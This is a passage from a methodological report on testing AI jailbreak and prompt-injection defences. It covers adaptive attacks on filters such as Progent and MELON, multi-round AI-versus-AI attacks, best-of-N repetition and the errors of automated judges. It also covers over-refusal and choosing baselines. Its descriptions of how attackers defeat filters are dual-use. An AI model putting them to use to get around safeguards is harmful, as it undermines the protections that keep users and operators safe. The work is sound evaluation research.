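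It is odd for an adaptive attack to do worse than a standard one. The team suspects that the changes meant to get past Progent also made the attack less persuasive to the model. The team could have checked this by running the adapted attack on the undefended model, but it ran only the standard attack there. One of the three groups of tasks was uninformative because no attack succeeded on those tasks even without Progent. On the banking tasks, the adapted attack did better than the standard one (3.7 percent versus 1.9 percent). The paper dismisses this difference as within one standard deviation, but it is larger than either standard deviation the paper reports.

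The team works for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own tools on this kind of defence, so it had a reason to hope that Progent would work. It acknowledges that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence, and that it did not try stronger, computer-optimised attacks. It also replaced the model that writes Progent's rules with a smaller one, which could have changed the result in either direction. For now, the study is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers.

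Jain and colleagues studied how much attackers gain from being able to keep trying. In their benchmark, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, one AI model attacks another in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the target's earlier replies, but the target starts afresh each round. They ran 945 battles of up to 15 rounds and calculated how many the attacker would have won with fewer rounds.

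| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3 to 19.0 percent. The figures rise with more rounds partly because the researchers had revised the scenarios so that attacks could succeed gradually.

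More rounds also give an attacker more chances to succeed by luck, so the researchers ran a separate comparison in which every attacker had 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while those that couldn't won none. Even without two doubtful wins, most of the benefit in those battles must have come from learning from earlier attempts.

The choice of attacker mattered too. Across the three targets, Claude Opus 4.6 won 17 percent of its battles as the attacker, and GPT-5.4 won only 5 percent. A company that wanted to report a low success rate could choose GPT-5.4 and truthfully say that an advanced AI model had attacked its product for 15 rounds. AI attackers also sometimes refuse to write an attack, which makes the target look safer than it is.

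Some developers of defences now test them more thoroughly. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports separate results for fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and ordinary usefulness, and treats the adaptive result as the main measure of robustness. *MINE* (2026) tests a defence of the same name against an attacker with full knowledge of the method. The attack succeeded 5 percent of the time on one set of documents and 23 percent on another. But the developers devised this attack themselves and report only one design, so the strength of the test depends on how well they could anticipate ways to defeat their own defence.

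### Checking that a failed attack was a competent one

An attack can fail because the defence is strong or because the attack is weak. The easiest way to start finding out which is to run the same attack with the defence switched off. The fixed attack in the first table never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so testing a filter on that model with that attack would have given a success rate of zero even if the filter did nothing. The automated attack succeeded 75 percent of the time against the same undefended model, which shows that there were many successful attacks for a filter to prevent.

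Success on an undefended system is a limited positive control. It shows that the attack can beat the model, but not whether it can get past a filter. To check that, the tester needs a defended system with a known flaw.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defended image classifier. Zimmermann and colleagues keep the whole classifier except its last step, which turns detected features into a label. They retrain that step so that, for every test picture, at least one small change within the rules is certain to produce the wrong label. They then run the attack from the paper that proposed the defence on this altered classifier. An attack good enough to test the real defence should find such changes, and they require it to do so for at least 95 percent of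 the pictures.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences, and the original attack failed it in 11 cases. One attack found the planted flaw only 4 percent of the time. A coding mistake had changed how the classifier behaved during the attack. After the researchers corrected the mistake and let the attack run for longer, it found the flaw every time. When they ran the corrected attack on the real defence, accuracy under attack fell from 60 percent to 1 percent or less. Another defence included a detector for altered pictures, which the original attack did not take into account. An attack that accounted for the detector reduced the defence's accuracy from 99 percent to below 12 percent.

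Other researchers had already broken most of these 13 defences, so weak original tests were to be expected, and 11 out of 13 should not be taken as the failure rate for published tests in general. The method also wrongly passed two flawed tests. In one, the attack was sound but its users had given it the wrong target. In the other, the planted flaw was so easy that random changes found it more than 75 percent of the time. Four improved attacks fell short of the 95 percent standard but still broke the real defence. A poor score on planted flaws is therefore a reason to doubt a claim that a defence held, but not an attack that succeeded.

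The company can't copy this procedure directly for a chatbot, but it could give the attackers two versions of the filter, one with its protection secretly removed for a narrow topic, without telling them which is which. If they don't find the gap, their failure against the real filter is only weak evidence that it works. The gap would have to be about as hard to find as a real one. Zimmermann and colleagues check the difficulty by measuring how often random attempts succeed. For the chatbot, the company could measure how often ordinary requests succeed when nobody has adapted them to get past the filter.

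Testers should also plot the attackers' success rate against their effort, because results at different levels of effort can give very different impressions. If the success rate is still rising when the attackers stop, as it was after 15 rounds in the battles between AI models, the result partly depends on when they stopped. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, that rise from 4.7 percent with one attempt to 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

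A flat curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that this particular attacker has stopped improving. The automated attack of Nasr and colleagues had up to 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200, but human participants still succeeded in the scenarios where it failed.

### How attackers can tilt a test

A critic can make a working defence appear to fail by breaking the rules of the test, most obviously by giving the attacker access that the threat model excludes. Carlini and colleagues say that an attack paper should always test a defence under the defence's own stated threat model. If a defence claims to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative, but it does not break the defence.

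It is harder to decide what an attacker may fairly know. People in computer security usually assume that attackers know how a defence works, because designs tend to leak. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. A password can meet both conditions, but the general design of a filter does not, so the company can't fairly complain that the critic knew how its filter worked. It could complain if the critic's program had access to the filter's internal confidence scores and ordinary users do not. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attack such scores when testing it against filters.

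A tester can measure how much an attacker's extra knowledge of a defence matters by running the attack with and without it. Nasr and colleagues did this for MELON on one model, and the attack's success rate rose from 76 percent to 95 percent when the attacker knew the defence in full. Even if MELON's builders objected that full knowledge was unfair, they would still have to explain the 76 percent success rate without it.

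Critics can also test the wrong thing. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six defences against 100 public attack prompts, without adapting the prompts. One defence monitors conversations and is supposed to halt them when they become dangerous. Its original description doesn't specify how to combine evidence from successive messages, so Pratap and colleagues supplied a rule. With that rule, the monitor missed 88 percent of the successful attacks. They argue that the rule is the most favourable one available, and they may be right, but the result is for their version of the monitor. Another defence flags statistically odd text, and its builders had claimed only that it works against attacks that produce such text. It flagged none of the 3,000 records of attacks in fluent language. This is a good reason not to rely on that filter alone, but it doesn't refute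 what its builders claimed.

Commercial filters raise a similar problem. A critic may spend a month attacking a version that the company has since replaced, or may install the filter incorrectly and not notice, because a broken filter lets attacks succeed, as the critic hoped they would. Before the attacks begin, the critic should record the version and ask the company to confirm that the copy works.

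Evaluators can also easily count harms that hardly matter. In one of Jain and colleagues' scenarios, an AI model drafts replies to customers, and the attacker wins if a forbidden referral code appears in any draft, even if only the attacker would receive it. In an open competition on the same scenarios, attackers won 19.6 percent of battles under the main rules and 14.4 percent under stricter rules that required the code to reach another customer. Looser rules can be reasonable too. In the main experiment, a broader definition of a leak raised the number of wins from 108 to 152. Jain and colleagues published all of these counts, so readers can choose the definition that fits the harm they care about.

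Leaving out inconvenient goals inflates an attack's success rate, just as counting trivial ones does. The Protect AI filter sometimes mistook secret information for an attack and deleted it, so the attacker could not steal it. Nasr and colleagues excluded those tasks when they calculated the filter's results because the filter had blocked the theft by accident, but a real attacker would still have failed to get the information. A critic who tries many attacks should also confirm the best one on new cases before reporting it.

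### Unlimited attackers and realistic budgets

The attack budget is the hardest choice to agree on. Nasr and colleagues argue against a tight limit. Security researchers normally assume a powerful attacker, so that the result depends on the defence and not on the tester's resources. On this view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary computer chips can beat in 24 hours is not fundamentally secure. A limit also gives the builder another setting to adjust. In the battles between AI models, a limit of one round would have given two of the three targets a perfect score.

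Some limits on the attacker are unavoidable, however. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker with no constraints could alter the model's own files, and no defence of this kind could prevent that. Many mitigations are meant only to make misuse slow and expensive. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, for example, the developer needs to know how long a novice would take, and cannot learn this from a successful attack by a team with unlimited computing power. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers.

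Their own data give some idea of how much the defences slowed the attack. It typically needed 13 queries to succeed against the undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46 with PIGuard, where it also failed more often. A program can easily send 33 more queries, but they might deter someone who has to type each one by hand and risks losing an account.

The right attackers for a test depend on the claim being tested. If a company claims that nobody can get past its filter, the right opponents are experts with a month and a large computer. A weekend of attempts by novices is the right test of a filter meant to stop novices, but their failure would be almost no evidence that the filter stops experts. Much of the argument over broken defences comes from critics who refute a claim the company never made, or from companies that test a filter against novices and advertise it as unbreakable.

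One test can inform both claims if the attackers get more than the agreed budget and record how much effort each success took. The tester can then report the results after a weekend and after a month, much as Jain and colleagues did with rounds. However, attackers who know they have a month may spend the first weekend reading, so it would be safer to have a separate group work to the shorter deadline.

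A realistic budget also has to allow for copying. An attack that takes an expert a month to find may take a novice five minutes to paste once the expert has posted it online. When Jain and colleagues replayed old attacks on the same model, the attacks worked again two times out of three. If the company's claim is about novices, the test should include any attack a novice could copy, however long an expert took to find it. The company could reasonably ask to leave out attacks it can show it would block before they spread.

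## Measuring success without distorting it

After both sides agree on who will attack the chatbot and for how long, someone still has to score the responses. Two honest testers can report very different attack success rates from the same responses, because the term can mean several things and every judge makes mistakes.

### Several rates from one set of attempts

Suppose the attackers make 10 attempts at each of 100 harmful goals. They achieve 10 of the goals on every attempt and another 20 on half of the attempts at each. They never achieve the other 70.

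| What the tester counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Goals achieved on a single attempt, picked at random | 20% on average |
| Successful attempts out of all 1,000 | 20% |
| Goals achieved at least once in ten attempts | 30% |
| Goals achieved on all ten attempts | 10% |

A critic could truthfully report an attack success rate of 30 percent while the company reports 10 percent, depending on how each counts repeated attempts. Most researchers who allow several attempts count a goal as achieved if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts it only if every attempt succeeds, because it studies how reliably attacks work. Under that rule, extra attempts can lower the rate but never raise it.

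The average success rate over all attempts estimates the same probability as the success rate on a single attempt, but with less random error, as long as each attempt repeats the first under the same conditions. If attackers learn as they go, later attempts will succeed more often and the two rates will differ.

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a goal succeeds, and suppose that the attempts are independent. The probability that K attempts all fail is (1 − p)^K, so:

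probability of at least one success in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K

An attempt that works only once in a hundred times (p = 0.01) looks feeble or devastating depending on K.

| Attempts (K) | Probability of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 392 | 98% |

This formula applies to one goal, and a tester can't use the average p for all goals in it. If p is 0.01 for each of 100 goals, 392 attempts at each should achieve about 98 of them. If p is 1 for one goal and 0 for the other 99, the average is still 0.01, but attackers will never achieve more than one goal. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) therefore lets p vary between goals. In its model, once the number of attempts is large, each doubling of attempts achieves a roughly constant fraction of the remaining goals, which is much slower than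 the simple formula predicts.

A tester who uses several attacks also has to choose how to combine their results. Suppose five attacks each achieve a different 20 of the 100 goals. The success rate is 100 percent if a goal counts when any attack works, and 20 percent if the tester reports the best single attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, deal with this by fixing the total number of queries, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each.

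### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates can be compared. They start from a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a success criterion, a distribution of goals and a set of conditions. The success criterion is an ideal rule for deciding which responses are harmful answers to which requests. The distribution of goals specifies the harmful requests of interest and how common each one is. The conditions include the attacker's method, resources and information. Together with a rule for counting attempts, these define the estimand, the true probability that the test is meant to estimate. An actual test uses a judge to approximate the ideal rule and a list of requests sampled from the goals.

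A comparison has to meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. A medical trial comparing three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition however many patients it had. Measurement validity means that each measured rate is a good estimate of its estimand, which it won't be if the judge is often wrong or the requests are badly chosen.

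Badly chosen requests are easy to overlook. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used to compare 17 attacks. Some were innocent questions, such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They thought a model would clearly break OpenAI's rules by complying with one of the ten requests in the political activities category. They considered seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. The original study had treated a success rate of over 80 percent in this category on two OpenAI models as a sign of weakness.

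Comparing categories of requests is risky even when every request is harmful. A chatbot that complies more often with requests about fraud than with requests about weapons may have been given easier requests about fraud. The comparison makes more sense if both sets of requests are typical of what real users send.

### Best of 392 against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a clear failure of coherence in a well-known study of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The study reported that its new attack succeeded 89 percent of the time and an established one 31 percent. But the established attack got one response to each request, while the new one got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), from which a program chose the most promising. A request with only a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would have a 98 percent chance of at least one success in 392. The new attack may still be better,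 but this comparison doesn't establish that. A closer comparison would have given the established attack 392 attempts too.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate on a single attempt stayed at about 20 percent under all but the most random settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 attempts rose steadily as the settings became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but a small chance on each attempt adds up to a much larger one over 49 attempts.

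They also tested the requests with no attack, sending each of the 160 unaltered to a small version of Llama 2 and collecting 50 responses. For 83 percent of the requests, the judge flagged at least one response as harmful. The best of the 17 attacks in the original comparison had scored 88 percent on this model, also with about 50 attempts, and most had scored below 60 percent. If repeating an unaltered request works nearly as well as a sophisticated attack, most of that attack's apparent success may come from the number of attempts.

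Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because their study used a different judge. They also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, to an unusually high 2.0. Some of the requests were harmless, so a model had no reason to refuse them.

Two later experiments also repeated plain requests to Llama 2. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used the same published classifier as Chouldechova and colleagues, as well as a language model with written scoring rules.

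| Experiment | Requests | Attempts at each | Temperature | Judge | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | 160 | 50 | 2.0 | Published classifier | 83% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | 100 | 0.8 | Same classifier | 80% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 50 | 100 | 0.8 | Language model with scoring rules | 50% |
| Luo and Han | 100 | 80 | 1.0 | Classifier from HarmBench, a standard test set | 9% |

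These results range from 9 to 83 percent, and the experiments used different requests, temperatures and judges. The number of attempts can't explain the range, since the experiment with the lowest rate allowed more attempts than the one with the highest. Only Nguyen and colleagues changed the judge alone, which moved their result by 30 points, so 83 percent is probably too high an estimate of how often repetition gets real help from Llama 2. But repetition can matter a great deal. In Luo and Han's experiment, 80 repeats achieved 98 percent of the goals on another open model, Vicuna. Anyone who reports an attack's success over many attempts should therefore also report how often plain requests succeed over the same number.

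### How a judge's mistakes change the result

Let α be the true share of responses that are successes for the attacker. The judge correctly flags some of these, and the share it flags is its true positive rate, or TPR. It also wrongly flags some of the failures, and that share is its false positive rate, or FPR. Adding the two groups of flagged responses gives:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

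The measured success rate is right for every true rate α only if the judge is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally safe, both with an α of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each system's responses correctly. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge flags 76 percent of the successes and 16 percent of the failures on the first system, and 90 and 30 percent on the second. A buyer would conclude that the second system is much less safe, although the only difference is in how the judge errs.

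If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured difference between them equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR). Suppose a filter cuts the success rate from 60 to 20 percent, and the judge flags 90 percent of successes and 10 percent of failures whether the filter is on or off. The measured rates will be 58 and 26 percent, so a cut of two-thirds will look like a cut of just over half.

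Mitigations often change what responses look like, so a tester can't assume that the judge's errors stay the same. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a judge wrongly flagged more responses from models with one well-known defence than from undefended ones. Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking of models. In a study that Chouldechova and colleagues discuss, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 and 36 percent.

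False positives also accumulate over many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly marks 1 percent of failed responses as successful, independently each time, it will credit an attacker who makes 50 attempts at each goal with 39.5 percent of the goals, even if every attempt failed. Making more attempts therefore raises an attack's measured success rate by giving the attack more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake.

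### How often judges are wrong

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results in several ways. The simplest, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases. Under this rule, one class of attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases, or 96.0 percent, and ranked first of the eight. Another method used a language model with scoring rules to check whether a response was specific and convincing as well as whether it was a refusal. Under that method, the same class of attack had four successes, or 2.7 percent, and ranked last.

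The researchers read 50 of the final responses to this class of attack, all from one model, and found that 31 merely restated the request, neither refusing nor helping. This shows that 96.0 percent is far too high, but 2.7 percent may also be wrong, because nobody checked the stricter judge against independent human labels. The judges also differed in more than strictness, since for another attack the published classifier found no successes while the language model put the success rate at 37.3 percent.

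Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5,269,564 responses from ten attacks on 25 models. One judge uses a stricter definition of success, so it was bound to report lower success rates. The gap between the judges also varied, with biases of up to 25 percent for particular attacks and 24 percent across models. That is enough to change which model looks safer, whereas a constant gap would have little effect on comparisons. The study had no human labels for these responses, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

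Beyer and colleagues found human labels for one published comparison, between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. An automated judge rated 87.5 percent of o1's responses and 78.9 percent of Claude's as safe. If the models were equally safe, a gap that large would appear by chance only about 0.4 percent of the time. According to the human labels, the figures were 92 and 90 percent, a gap that chance would produce 38 percent of the time. The judge had underrated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more. Beyer and colleagues had to estimate the automated figures from a chart, and they accept that larger internal tests support OpenAI's overall conclusions.

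*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) is more encouraging. Mu ran six judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. On the first, which had 400 responses, the best judge, JADES, agreed with people 92.3 percent of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8 percent of failed jailbreaks as successful. The HarmBench classifier agreed 88.3 percent of the time. JADES could have had an advantage on this set because the same team created both, but it also came first on the second set, which the creators of a rival judge had assembled.

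A judge can have high accuracy and still report many false successes. In Mu's second set, people labelled only 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a program that always answered "failure" would have been right 78 percent of the time. One judge was 85.5 percent accurate on this set, yet more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that four common judges do only slightly better than chance, a much worse result than Mu's. In one setting, the HarmBench classifier was right 45 percent of the time. The results probably differ mainly because of the choice of responses. People labelled 6,642 responses for this study, all of which another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify, so the low accuracy doesn't apply to ordinary responses.

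But an attack's success rate depends on the flagged responses, and people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22 percent (the paper gives the right counts but attaches the percentages to the wrong groups). On one model, an attack that tried each goal up to 10,000 times had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because for some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

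So the tester of the chatbot's filter can't rely on a judge's published accuracy. Someone has to measure the judge's errors on this chatbot's responses to these attacks, with the filter on and off.

### What a refusal count leaves out

A tester who only counts refusals can't tell whether the other responses would help a wrongdoer. For example, a chatbot might answer a request for a poison with confident nonsense, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help much. Stricter judges ask whether a response is specific and convincing, but a response can be both and still be wrong. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human labellers counted compliance with a harmful request as harmful even if the instructions would have failed in practice.

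That is a reasonable choice for testing whether the model's training holds. To judge how much a novice poisoner would gain, someone with the relevant expertise has to read the response. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the right criterion depends on the harm. Instructions for a poison are dangerous only if they work, but a threatening letter causes harm as soon as someone reads it. Incomplete answers are also hard to score, because the missing part may be easy to find elsewhere.

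A filter must also let harmless requests through. One that blocked every request would reduce the attack success rate to zero but would be useless. Over-refusal therefore needs its own measurement, using harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon so that it pops. Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences report over-refusal properly, although measuring it takes only one response per request and no attack.

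Even a low rate of over-refusal can affect many people. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and that the filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests and 2 percent of harmless ones. It will block about 22 harmless requests for every dangerous one. The company may accept that ratio to prevent poisonings, but is unlikely to accept it to prevent bad language.

A mitigation can also make a model less useful without causing refusals, for instance by making its answers vaguer. Luo and Han measured this by having another AI model judge the defended model's answers to ordinary requests against a reference model's, adjusting for length because judges tend to favour longer answers. They discarded defences that damaged the answers too much and tested only the rest against attacks. A tester can learn little about over-refusal from ordinary requests, because few of them look dangerous, and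 so needs to measure both answer quality and over-refusal. Two filters are easiest to compare when they refuse harmless requests equally often.

### Picking the flattering number

The choice of how many attempts to allow and how to score them leaves a lot of room for someone who wants a particular result. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded 0 percent of the time on one attempt, whichever judge scored them. With 100 attempts and keyword matching, the same requests succeeded 100 percent of the time. Both definitions of success have appeared in published research, so a company could report the first figure and a critic the second.

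Averages are just as easy to distort. Across all eight attacks and three models, the mean success rate was 68.3 percent under keyword matching, 26.8 percent under the language model and 20.0 percent under the classifier. Including the plain requests as if they were a ninth attack lowers these figures to 62.1, 24.7 and 17.9 percent.

A researcher promoting a new attack can do the same with the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues first let one attack run five separate searches for each goal and gave another a single response. The first attack succeeded 64 percent of the time and the second 32 percent. They then limited the first attack to one search and gave the second five responses, the most either could now get. This time the first succeeded 16 percent of the time and the second 66 percent. Because the researchers changed both the number of searches and the number of responses, they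 can't tell how much each mattered. But a supporter of either attack could have published only the comparison that favored it.

Results can be distorted unintentionally. An attack program often uses a judge to decide which responses are promising. If the same judge also scores the final result, the program may have found ways to score well with that judge instead of ways to get harmful help. Nguyen and colleagues disclose that this could have happened in their study, because two of the attacks used the model that later scored them. Using a different judge for the final score reduces the risk.

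### Agreeing on the measure

The company and the critic should write down what counts as success before anyone sees a response. For the poison example, they might require enough correct detail to get a novice past a step that would otherwise stop them. They should also agree on how many attempts each goal gets and whether one success is enough. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting both the rate per attempt and the cumulative rate, along with what the tester did when an attack succeeded early. Stopping at the first flagged response saves money, but if the flag was a mistake, the tester won't learn whether a later attempt would have worked.

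People should then label a sample of responses without knowing which system or attack produced them, or whether the filter was on. The tester should set aside responses that consist only of the filter's standard message, since they would reveal that the filter was on and don't need a label. The sample has to include responses that the judge did not flag, or nobody will find the successes it missed. If real successes are rare, the tester can include extra flagged responses, as long as the calculation corrects for them. At least two people should label each response, because people also disagree, and the tester should decide in advance how to settle their differences.

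Once the tester has estimated the judge's error rates from these labels, the earlier formula can run in reverse:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two equally safe systems, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, which are both 0.5. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* how to add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty about both the judge and the responses. In one of their examples, the judge correctly classifies 90 percent of one kind of response and 70 percent of the other, and it takes about 200 human labels to make the interval narrower than ten percentage points. Collecting more responses without more labels would not help. When labelling is too expensive for that, Beyer and colleagues suggest checking at least 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence.

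The tester needs separate labels for the chatbot with the filter on and with it off, because the judge's error rates may differ between the two. Estimating the error rates on one system and using them for both needs fewer labels but can distort the comparison. In the example, applying the first system's error rates to the second would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, which would make two equally safe systems look further apart than the raw figures did. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case with two models answering exam questions, where sharing the error rates produced a confident result in favour of the worse model. If TPR and FPR are nearly equal, the judge can hardly tell successes from failures. The tester then needs a better judge, because the correction divides by the difference between the two rates, and dividing by a number close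 to zero magnifies every error.

This correction works for rates per response. When a goal counts as achieved after one success in many attempts, it is safer to have people read the flagged responses for each goal until they confirm a success or have read them all. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal.

The tester should save every response, including failed and repeated attempts, along with the model's settings, the version of the judge and each score. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies were not detailed enough for them to recalculate the results. With a complete log, a critic who distrusts the company's judge can apply another one to the same responses, and a company that objects to counting an attack as successful if any of 100 attempts works can calculate the success rate for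 a single attempt. The log will contain any harmful answers the attackers obtained, so the tester should share it only with people who have agreed to keep it secure.

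## Choosing what to compare the mitigation with

Whether a filter that lets through 20 attacks in 100 is any good depends on the baseline, and each baseline supports a different claim.

### Five comparisons

| Compare the filtered chatbot with | If the filter does better, this supports the claim that |
|---|---|
| The same chatbot with no filter | The filter does something |
| The same chatbot with a cheap measure, such as an extra sentence in its instructions | The filter offers more than the cheap measure does |
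| The same chatbot with the best existing filter, tuned just as carefully | The filter improves on what people already have |
| The same chatbot with the filter minus the part that supposedly does the work | The filter works for the reason its makers give |
| The complete product with every other safeguard but without this filter | Adding the filter makes the product safer |

Testing a filter on its own can mislead a company that already has other safeguards. Luo and Han tried defences individually and in combination against five attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5. One filter that checks the model's answers lowered the attacks' success rates by an average of 15.8 percent alone. Two other answer filters together lowered them by 83.7 percent, and adding the first filter to that pair raised the reduction only to 84.6 percent. A company that already runs the pair should judge the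 first filter by the extra 0.9 points.

To measure how much a back-up filter helps, the tester has to switch off the main filter. Otherwise, the main filter may never fail during the test, leaving the back-up nothing to catch.

### Weak rivals and impossible ones

A new method looks better when it is compared with a weak baseline, meaning a poor alternative. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, counted how often this happens in research that uses machine learning to try to solve the equations for moving fluids faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 82 articles they found that compared the two for speed, 76 claimed that machine learning was faster. They judged that 60 of those 76 (79 percent) had used a weak baseline.

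McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules. The first was to compare speeds only at equal accuracy, or accuracy only at equal speed. A standard method runs faster if its user accepts a rougher answer, so ignoring this rule could make a method look hundreds of times faster than the same method run at higher accuracy. The second was to compare against a standard method that is efficient for the problem at hand. Articles that followed both rules tended to report smaller gains.

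McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method did better in seven. In one, a 24-fold speed-up from machine learning became a tenfold slowdown. In another, machine learning's lead shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7. The ten were mostly much-cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. McGreivy and Hakim also decided which standard methods counted as efficient, though they accepted an article's baseline when they were unsure. Some of the weak baselines were probably honest mistakes, since even specialists find it hard to predict which numerical method will be fastest.

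A critic can make a filter look worse than it should by comparing it with something nobody can have. One such comparison is with a perfect filter. If the company's filter lets 20 attacks through and every other filter lets 30 through, the company's filter is the best available, even though it isn't perfect. A less obvious way is to test five rival filters, note which one did best on each kind of request, and compare the company's filter with those best results combined. No customer could get those results, because nobody knew in advance which filter to trust with which request.

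An absolute standard is fair if the company claimed to meet one, or if the decision to deploy depends on a fixed limit on harm.

### Simple rivals in safety research

A simple baseline outperformed a popular steering tool in one test. Steering means changing a model's internal activity while it writes, to change what it writes. The tool was the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, some of which match recognisable concepts. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested whether turning up a feature would make two open models include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an answer did well only if it included the concept, followed the user's instructions and read fluently. Sparse autoencoders averaged 0.165, while simply telling the model to include the concept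 averaged 0.894.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects a concept in a text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, sparse autoencoders scored 0.695, and a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914. When the researchers used labelled examples to pick better features, the sparse autoencoders' score rose to 0.917. So much of the low detection score came from the way people had matched features with concepts, though picking better features did not improve steering.

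Mentioning a bridge is not a safety matter, and nobody in this test tried to undo the steering. An instruction that works here could fail when a user argues against it. Still, anyone who proposes steering as a mitigation should show that it works better than a written instruction when people try to defeat both.

Specialised defences against prompt injection can also be compared with a simple one. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, asked an ordinary language model to find and delete planted instructions before an agent read them. They compared this with specialised defences on AgentDojo, using four standard attacks. Without any defence, 54.5 percent of attacks succeeded.

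| Defence | Clean data wrongly flagged | Planted instructions missed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor using GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| PromptArmor using GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| Protect AI's filter | 28.4% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| DataSentinel | 0.1% | 48.8% | 38.6% |

Shi and colleagues, who built PromptArmor, recommend it as a standard baseline for new defences. They report that it also withstood adaptive attacks, though they had an interest in that result. Its success depends heavily on the model it uses. With GPT-3.5, it did worse than MELON, a more elaborate defence that let 3.2 percent of attacks succeed.

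Earlier researchers had concluded that prompting alone could not get an ordinary model to do this job. Shi and colleagues attributed that to older models and careless prompts, and found that naive prompts still make poor defences. A simple baseline therefore needs some care too, and it may be worth testing again when better models appear.

Luo and Han found that adding a plain safety reminder to each request lowered attack success by an average of 18.1 percent, while two pieces of text optimised by computer for the same purpose lowered it by 2.1 and 2.2 percent. The optimised text might do better on other models. All three were much weaker than most of the filters in the same study, so the reminder is mainly useful as a minimum that more elaborate additions to a prompt should beat.

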